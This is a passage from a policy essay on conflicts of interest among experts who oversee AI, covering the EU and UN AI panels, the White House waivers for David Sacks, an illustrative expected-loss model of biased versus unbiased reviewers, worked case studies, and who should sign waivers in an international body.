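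While governments were still negotiating the panel, *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), published by Oxford's AI governance initiative, suggested a stricter standard under which members would have no direct ties to industry or governments. The resulting panel meets neither condition. Besides the company employees, it includes a research director at Australia's national science agency and the chair of a Japanese government committee on AI strategy.

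The half about industry would have been fairly easy to adopt. Removing the five employees of large companies would have left 35 members, and the panel could still have consulted the five informally, as the resolution allows with any outside expert. The half about governments is harder because in many countries the state employs or funds most of the leading AI researchers, so a strict version could leave those countries with hardly any candidates. Governments may also take a report more seriously if they had some say in choosing its authors. A rule that barred only officials who make AI policy would remove the clearest cases with fewer drawbacks.

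The UN panel allows no more than two members from the same institution, but the EU call sets no such limit. Three members of the EU panel, including the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, belong to one centre at the University of Cambridge, and two more used to. A shared affiliation isn't a financial conflict, but colleagues often share funders and assumptions, so five people with a common background may add less independent judgment than five without one.

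The UN doesn't appear to have adopted a procedure for handling members' conflicts since the September criticism. The panel could adopt one without returning to the General Assembly, because the resolution doesn't prevent it from setting its own recusal rules.

### The White House waivers for David Sacks

The American example is a single adviser, David Sacks, a technology investor whom Donald Trump chose to lead White House policy on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks worked part-time as a special government employee, the status most FDA advisers have, and kept his role at Craft Ventures, the investment firm he had co-founded.

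In 2025 the White House counsel's office gave Sacks two waivers, one for cryptocurrency and a later one for AI. Both relied on the (b)(1) test, which requires an official's remaining interest to be too small to be likely to affect the integrity of his work. The test that weighs an expert's value against the conflict covers only work on an advisory committee. Sacks also co-chaired such a committee, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, but the waivers were for his separate role as adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, so they had to depend on the size of his holdings rather than the value of his expertise.

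Before taking part, Sacks and Craft sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency investments, at least $85 million of which was his own, according to the cryptocurrency waiver. He had also sold or was selling AI-related holdings, including stakes in Amazon, Meta and xAI. He kept interests in many private companies and funds, which are much harder to sell quickly than listed shares.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, objected that he was guiding national policy on cryptocurrency while leading a firm that invested in it. In November 2025, The New York Times counted 708 technology investments he still held, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. His filings described most of those companies as makers of software or hardware. The newspaper also found that the public documents didn't show what his remaining stakes were worth or when he had sold others, so outsiders couldn't tell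 whether his policies had made him richer.

Sacks's spokeswoman called the story of a conflict false and said that he had followed the rules for special government employees, that the Office of Government Ethics had decided which kinds of AI investment he needed to sell, and that public service had cost him money. Part of this reply is fair. By 2025 almost any software company could claim a tie to AI, and 449 small stakes may be worth less than one large one. Selling at least $85 million in assets is also a much bigger sacrifice than most advisers make.

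The (b)(1) test depends on the size of the stake, which the public couldn't see. Comparing a stake with the official's total wealth makes this worse when the official is very rich. The FDA found in January 2025 that shares amounting to less than 5% of a member's investments were too small to matter, which for an adviser with $500,000 means less than $25,000. For an investor with $500 million, the same percentage would allow almost $25 million. A stake of that size may tempt a very rich person less than it would anyone else, but it probably still tempts him. Adding a dollar limit to the percentage, like the $50,000 the FDA once applied, would deal with this.

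An adviser like Sacks also has more influence than a panel member. One biased vote among 13 or 60 rarely changes a result, but a White House adviser can recommend a policy without persuading colleagues who hold no shares. An adviser should therefore face a stricter test than a committee member, but US law applies the same (b)(1) test to both.

### Which bodies publish a test?

Of the three, only the United States has a published legal test for letting a person with a financial conflict take part. The EU publishes its definition of a conflict and a list of possible restrictions, but leaves the choice among them to Commission staff. At the UN, any decision after disclosure is discretionary, and the founding resolution doesn't specify who makes it.

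| | EU panel | UN panel | US officials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can a developer's current employee serve? | No | Yes | Only within the financial conflict rules |
| Can the public see the ties? | Yes, in published declarations | The resolution doesn't require it | In part, through filings and waivers |
| Who decides what to do about a conflict? | Commission staff | Nobody named | The appointing agency or the White House |
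| Is there a published test for taking part anyway? | No | No | Yes |

A published test gives critics a standard for judging a decision, though the Sacks waivers show that it doesn't guarantee a strict one. Warren could argue that Sacks's stakes were too large because the legal test concerns their size. If the EU let a shareholder in one AI company help draft an alert about a rival's model, critics could see the shares in her declaration but would have no published standard for judging whether the Commission should have excluded her.

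## How could an AI oversight body decide a particular case?

Even the American test for a need-based waiver includes no method for weighing an expert's value against the danger of a conflict of interest. A simple calculation can show which factors matter most. All its numbers are illustrative assumptions.

### When is a biased specialist better than an unbiased generalist?

Suppose an oversight body must decide whether to approve a new AI model that has a 20% chance of being unsafe. Approving an unsafe model does 10 units of harm, and rejecting a safe one does 1. A generalist with no ties judges correctly 70% of the time. He approves an unsafe model in 6% of cases (30% of the 20%) and rejects a safe one in 24% (30% of the 80%). His expected loss, or average harm per case, is 0.06 × 10 + 0.24 × 1 = 0.84.

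A specialist with a tie to the developer reads the evidence correctly 90% of the time. But when the evidence suggests to her that the model is unsafe, she reports that it is safe with probability *b*, perhaps without realizing it. As *b* rises, she misses more dangers and raises slightly fewer false alarms, so her expected loss is 0.28 + 1.72*b*. She does better than the generalist as long as *b* is below about 0.33. On these numbers, the body should choose her even if she misreports a quarter of the dangers she sees.

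Now suppose a panel of five generalists or five specialists decides by majority vote. The generalists make their mistakes independently. The specialists all own shares in the developer and have the same bias, so with probability *b* all five report "safe" whatever the evidence, and otherwise they all report honestly.

| Who decides | Expected loss | Better than the same number of generalists if |
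| --- | --- | --- |
| One generalist | 0.84 | |
| One specialist | 0.28 + 1.72*b* | *b* is below 0.33 |
| Five generalists | 0.457 | |
| Five specialists with a shared bias | 0.024 + 1.976*b* | *b* is below 0.22 |
| Four generalists and one specialist | 0.308 + 0.455*b* | *b* is below 0.33 |

Voting corrects independent errors but not a shared bias. It nearly halves the generalists' loss, because three of the five rarely misjudge the same model. It also eliminates almost all of the specialists' honest mistakes, but when their shared bias affects them, all five vote for release. If their biases were independent, the limit on *b* would be about 0.27 instead of 0.22.

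A lone specialist among four generalists affects the result only when the others split 2–2, which happens about 26% of the time. Of the three panels in the table, five specialists do best if *b* is below 0.19, the mixed panel does best between 0.19 and 0.33, and the generalists do best above that. If a body doesn't know how biased its specialists are, it therefore has a good reason to seat one rather than five.

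The answer also depends on the costs. If a missed danger costs 100 instead of 10, the limit for five specialists compared with five generalists falls from 0.22 to 0.16. But at that cost the body would do better to reject every model than to listen to the generalists, since blanket rejection costs 0.80 and the generalists' mistakes cost 3.39. The specialists beat blanket rejection only if *b* is below about 0.03. (Even at the original costs, blanket rejection is slightly better than a single generalist, though not better than five.)

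Nobody can observe *b* directly, because a member's report doesn't reveal what she privately thought, and the FDA voting studies give only a rough estimate. An honest specialist in this example reports "safe" 74% of the time. If a tie multiplied her odds of doing so by 1.49, Pham-Kanter's figure for exclusive ties, *b* would be about 0.27. The confidence interval around 1.49 corresponds to values of *b* from 0.03 to 0.46, so the data can't show whether a specialist with such a tie is better or worse than a generalist. The calculation is more useful for comparing ways to set up a panel than for deciding whether one person passes.

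### Steps for deciding a case

An oversight body could work through the following steps and stop as soon as one of them solves the problem:

1. Write down the question and the skill it needs. "Is this model safe?" is too broad. "Did the developer run enough trials to detect a rare failure?" needs a statistician, who may have no ties to the industry.
2. Search for people with that skill and no conflict, and record whom the body approached and what they answered.
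3. Classify the tie by its kind, its size, whether it continues, and which answers from the panel would make it more valuable.
4. End the tie if possible, for example by having the expert sell her shares or finish a contract.
5. Narrow her role. If the panel needs her knowledge but not her vote, it can question her as a witness.
6. If the panel still needs her judgment, grant a waiver for one matter, publish it before the meeting and give it an end date.
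7. If the body would otherwise lack the legal power to act, bring back only as many conflicted members as it needs for a quorum.

The search for an expert without a conflict deserves the most care. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations (2021), an agency considering a waiver for a committee member may take into account how unique her qualifications are and how hard it would be to find a similar person without a conflict. The rules set no standard for how thorough the search must be, so the written record should show how many people the agency approached.

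To classify a tie, the body has to decide whether it is current. The IPCC has a sensible rule for future jobs, which counts a pending application as an interest but not the mere possibility of applying one day. An AI body could adopt that rule and also ask its members to report any approach from a developer during their term.

The US regulations are also a good model for the waiver document. It should describe the interest, the matter and any limits on what the member may do, and an official must sign it before the member takes part.

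An AI waiver needs an end date partly because a holding can change in value within days. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), so a buyer of 170 shares paid $14,110, just under the $15,000 that a US official may own in a company under review. The shares opened at $111.50 on the first day of trading and closed that Friday at $88.30, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The buyer's holding was worth $18,955 at the opening and $15,011 at Friday's close, over the limit both times. The regulations suggest a standing order with a broker to sell whenever the holding exceeds $15,000.

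### A former employee with unvested shares

An engineer left a developer nine months ago and has joined a body about to review the developer's newest model. Her departure agreement lets 2,000 unvested shares keep vesting for two more years. At Anthropic's closing price that Friday, they would be worth $176,600. Many insiders have far more at stake. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, put the combined holdings of the company's roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. A few very large holdings probably raise that average well above the typical employee's.

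The body starts by searching for another expert, and it may well find nobody else who knows how this company trains its models. US ethics officials have said that someone who owns a company's stock may not take part in a matter affecting the company, even if the matter probably won't change the stock's price, according to Fedweek, a news service for federal employees. The engineer could not satisfy them by arguing that one review is unlikely to move the share price.

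Ending the tie is difficult because even vested shares may be subject to a lock-up, a period after a public offering when insiders can't sell. Billions of Anthropic shares were still locked up when MarketWatch reported on the offering. The developer could let her shares vest early, but the company under review would then be doing its reviewer a favor. *Impartiality in Performing Official Duties*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, disqualifies officials for two years from matters involving a former employer that gave them an extraordinary payment before they entered government, unless the agency waives the disqualification. Early vesting might count as such a payment.

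She could give up the shares. Under the Office of Government Ethics' one-year rule on former employers, she would then need only an appearance authorization, and only for the next three months.

If she keeps the shares, the body should recuse her from this review and question her as a witness about the training method. A waiver would be a mistake, because the panel needs her knowledge more than her vote. She would also have to sit out most other reviews of single models until she could sell, because her shares could gain if the body delayed a rival's model. So the body would do better to hire her as a technical adviser on other subjects and offer her a voting seat later.

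A different kind of payment from the same employer might create much less of a conflict. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) gives the example of an environmental official who will receive a fixed $500 a month from a waste company's pension plan. Checking the company's compliance with hazardous waste rules won't affect its ability to pay him, so he has no disqualifying financial interest, although he should still consider whether people would doubt his impartiality. An AI developer that wants its former staff to be eligible for public panels could offer cash instead of shares to everyone who leaves, as part of its normal pay plan.

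### An academic with free model access from several developers

A professor studies how AI models deceive their users. Four developers give her free access to their models, and one of them has a new model under review. She owns no shares and takes no fees.

US law counts the interests of her university as well as her own, if the decision would affect them directly and predictably. The 2009 regulations describe a researcher whose university is helping a company develop a kidney dialysis device. He may serve on a panel reviewing the same company's heart device, because the panel's conclusions won't affect the university's contract. He may not help review the dialysis device, because the contract requires the university to do any further tests the panel asks for.

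The professor could usually review a model if her free access didn't depend on the result. She would have a conflict if the developer had agreed to pay her laboratory for any extra tests the panel requested. She should stay out of any discussion of her own earlier tests of that model, except to answer questions.

A developer can withdraw free access without giving a reason. The oversight body could protect her against this by paying for her access itself during her term, or by asking all four companies to guarantee in writing that her access will continue until a year after she leaves. Either would probably cost less than finding and training a replacement. With that protection, she could participate fully, including voting, once an official had told the other members about her access, and she would not need a financial waiver.

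Having four suppliers makes her less dependent on any one of them, but it doesn't reduce her conflict of interest on every question. If the body considered a rule requiring developers to give academics free access, she would gain from it whoever the developers were, so she would lean against the companies that help her.

### A rival developer's engineer

An engineer at one developer offers to help judge another developer's model. He has trained systems of the same size and would probably notice weaknesses that others missed.

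In the calculation above, his bias would do less harm than that of someone tied to the developer under review. His employer gains if the body rejects the model, so he is more likely to raise a false alarm than to hide a danger. If *b* is now the chance that he reports "unsafe" when he thinks the model is safe, his expected loss is 0.28 + 0.52*b*. Even if *b* were 1, his expected loss would be 0.80, slightly below the lone generalist's 0.84. But this result assumes that a false alarm does only a tenth as much harm as a missed danger, and a company whose model he had blocked would dispute that.

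An exemption in US rules already lets a competitor's employee take part in one limited way. The non-voting industry representative on an FDA device panel may discuss a company's lens implant even if she works for, and owns shares in, a company that makes a competing product. A consumer representative on the same panel who owned $30,000 of shares in the lens maker would need a waiver, because the exemption covers only the interests of the group that a member represents.

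A similar seat would be riskier on an AI panel because of what the engineer might learn. A review of a frontier model could include unreleased test results and details of how the company trained it, and he would take that knowledge back to his job. The IPCC's definition of a conflict covers this problem because it includes any interest that could create an unfair advantage for a person or organization, so an expert can have a conflict even if his judgment is objective.

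The body should therefore keep him off the panel and away from confidential files. It could send him written questions about methods that several companies use, such as whether further training can easily remove a model's safeguards. It could then let the company under review see and answer his replies. A waiver would be hard to justify, since recently retired engineers and outside evaluators could do most of the work he offers.

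### A rule for all developers when every member has a tie

A seven-member committee must recommend how much computing power a developer can use before its model needs outside testing. The committee's quorum is four, and every member has some tie to the industry:

| Member's tie | What US rules would allow |
| --- | --- |
| Job at a large developer | Probably recusal |
| Job at a smaller developer | Probably recusal |
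| Continuing consulting contract with a developer | Recusal or a waiver if the rule would affect the contract |
| $40,000 of publicly traded shares in one developer | Take part after selling $15,000 of them |
| $60,000 in a fund that specializes in AI companies | Take part after selling $10,000 of it |
| Free model access | Usually take part |
| Job at a developer that ended three years ago, no shares | Take part |

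The exemption for general rules doesn't cover work as an independent contractor, according to the Department of Health and Human Services' *Ethics Training for Special Government Employees*, so it probably wouldn't help the consultant. It probably wouldn't help the two employees either, because a threshold could affect their companies differently from other developers. The regulations give a similar example. An official on leave from a university can't help design a jet propulsion grant program that is legally open to every university, because few have the equipment to compete and only two or three, including his own, are likely to win the money.

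That leaves four members who can take part without a waiver, just enough for a quorum. A committee whose members all have ties can still reach a quorum once it has sorted the ties and some members have sold a few shares. The limits are also quite generous to ordinary investors. A member with $100,000 in a diversified fund that included every AI developer wouldn't need to sell anything.

These four meet the legal limits but could still share a bias toward the industry. The shareholder and the fund investor would both lose money if testing were expensive, and the other two may sympathize with the industry. Voting wouldn't cancel out a shared bias, so the body should fill the three empty places with people from outside the industry, such as specialists in setting safety thresholds for other technologies. It could also have the full committee discuss which dangers the tests should cover, then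 leave the choice of threshold to the members without shares.

If one of the four fell ill, the committee should wait or find a temporary member, because a body that only gives advice could hardly rely on the rule of necessity.

### Who should sign waivers in an international body?

In the United States, the official who appoints an adviser also signs the waiver, after consulting the Office of Government Ethics when practicable. An international body can't easily copy this. The UN General Assembly appoints the members of its AI panel from a list that the Secretary-General recommends. A vote by 193 governments on one scientist's shareholdings would be slow and political, and a Secretary-General who signed the waiver would be defending their own recommendation.

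The IPCC has a better arrangement. Under its current policy, a working group's bureau screens its own authors but should refer any exception for a "unique contribution" to a separate conflict of interest committee for a decision. That committee consists of the elected members of the IPCC's Executive Committee and two legal experts from the UN's environment and weather agencies. Nobody may consider their own case. The main weakness is that the scientists who lead the reports outnumber the outside lawyers, and those scientists have a reason to keep a useful author.

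An AI oversight body could give the decision to three outsiders: two ethics officers from other international organizations and a scientist who can judge whether the panel really needs the expert. None of them should come from the expert's country or from the home country of the developer under review. The body's staff would prepare the record of the search but would not vote on the waiver.

Governments will also want a way to object. The IPCC lets an expert ask for a review if it finds she has a conflict, but its policy gives no such right to a government that thinks it was too lenient. Arms control treaties give governments much more power. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a country can reject any proposed inspector within 30 days of receiving the list and can object to an approved one later, without giving a reason. But it can't remove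 anyone from a team once it has received notice of that team's inspection. If refusals leave too few inspectors, the head of the organization must refer the problem to its Executive Council.

Nuclear inspections show the danger of letting governments choose their inspectors. A model agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), posted by the Federation of American Scientists, requires a country's consent to each inspector and refers repeated refusals to the agency's board. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several inspectors with rare knowledge of uranium enrichment. Grossi (2023), in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, said that Iran had now removed about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country, and acknowledged that Iran's agreement formally permitted this. Iran didn't need to show that any inspector was biased.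 It called the move retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States and three European countries, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023).

The United States or China could do the same to an AI body by rejecting the few evaluators who understood its companies' models, so governments should have a right to object but not a veto. For example, any member country could challenge a waiver within 15 days of its publication if it named an undeclared tie or a qualified person the search had missed. Three different reviewers would then have 10 days to decide. Until they decided, the expert could answer questions but not vote. After their decision, a country could reopen the case only if it found a new fact.

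Those reviewers must be in place before the first dispute. In 2020 the United States alleged that a member of the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, its highest panel of judges, was affiliated with a government. Canada and the EU said the complaint would have to wait until the Appellate Body was working again, according to WITA's *WTO dispute settlement*. The body had too few members to hear appeals because the United States had blocked new appointments. A country could paralyze an AI panel in the same way if the panel's members had to judge complaints about one another.

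### Making the pool larger

Waivers let an oversight body manage with the experts it has. The body can also spend money to have more experts to choose from, and different kinds of spending address different shortages. The costs below are rough assumptions about one medium-sized body.

| Measure | What it changes | Assumed annual cost | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay 13 members $3,000 a day for 20 days | More people can attend | $780,000 | Does little for people who would lose a developer's salary or shares |
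| Buy computing and model access for 50 research groups | Fewer academics depend on developers | $5 million | Developers may still control access to unreleased models |
| Employ 100 career evaluators at $500,000 each, including overheads | More people have the skill | $50 million | Takes years, and developers may hire them away |

Paying members and buying access to models are cheap enough that an oversight body should do both before it relies on waivers. In the earlier illustration of 1,000 researchers, only two had tested frontier models, had no ties and could attend. Doubling the share who could attend, from 20% to 40%, would raise the number of candidates to four. So would doubling the share who didn't depend on grants or free access from developers, from 25% to 50%. Doing both would raise it to eight.

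Public computing is less useful if researchers can use it only to run models that anyone can download. An expert learns more about a frontier model by testing that model, so the government may have to pay the developer for access or require access by law. A levy on developers could cover the cost. The money would still come from the industry, but no company could choose who received it or cut off a critic.

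Career evaluators are the most expensive option and probably the only one that can supply enough people who understand frontier models in depth. They take time to train. Grossi told reporters that it takes a long time to prepare nuclear inspectors with the necessary experience and skills, according to Newsday. AI evaluators' knowledge may go out of date faster than inspectors' knowledge of enrichment, since developers change their methods every few months. Long secondments to developers would keep their knowledge current, but evaluators might then come to see problems as the companies do.

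### Objections to this method

People who favor strict exclusion can argue that each of the procedure's seven steps gives officials a chance to reach the answer they want. The officials running the search know whom they want to keep, and each waiver can look reasonable even as the panel fills up with people from the industry. Waivers also make training independent experts less urgent. A flat ban is easier for outsiders to check and gives the body a reason to spend money on the alternatives.

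This argument is strong when a conflicted expert can contribute enough in a narrower role. A panel deciding on one developer's model can nearly always hear the expert as a witness, so it would lose little from a flat ban on votes by people who currently work for that company or hold shares in it above a small limit. The argument is weaker for ties such as free model access, where a ban would remove many of the people who know how to test a frontier model. A published cap of one waiver per panel would address the worry about numbers, and it is consistent with the calculation, in which the mixed panel does better when bias is uncertain.

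Supporters of wide waivers can reply that the calculation overstates the generalists' accuracy. Frontier AI may be so unfamiliar that an outsider is right only 60% of the time. Five such generalists would have an expected loss of 0.89, worse than blanket rejection, and five specialists with a shared bias would be the best choice as long as *b* was below about 0.39. Witnesses are also an imperfect substitute for members, because a witness who has left the room will not notice if the panel misunderstands her answer. IAP, a global network of science academies, decided against rigid rules on conflicts for its study panels, partly because the most competent people in a field often hold several positions that could look like conflicts.

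These points justify some flexibility but not waivers for everyone. A panel can call a witness back, or send her the factual part of its draft to correct. If outsiders are right only 60% of the time, that also strengthens the case for training career evaluators, who would have the skill without the financial tie.

Delay is a more serious problem for this method. A search, a 15-day notice and a 10-day review could take longer than a developer is willing to wait, and if the law lets the developer release the model in the meantime, it could be released without any review. The body can do much of the work in advance by keeping a list of experts whose ties to each developer it has already classified. After a sudden incident, it could grant a waiver lasting a few days, publish it the same day, and ask a second group of experts to check the conclusions once the emergency is over.
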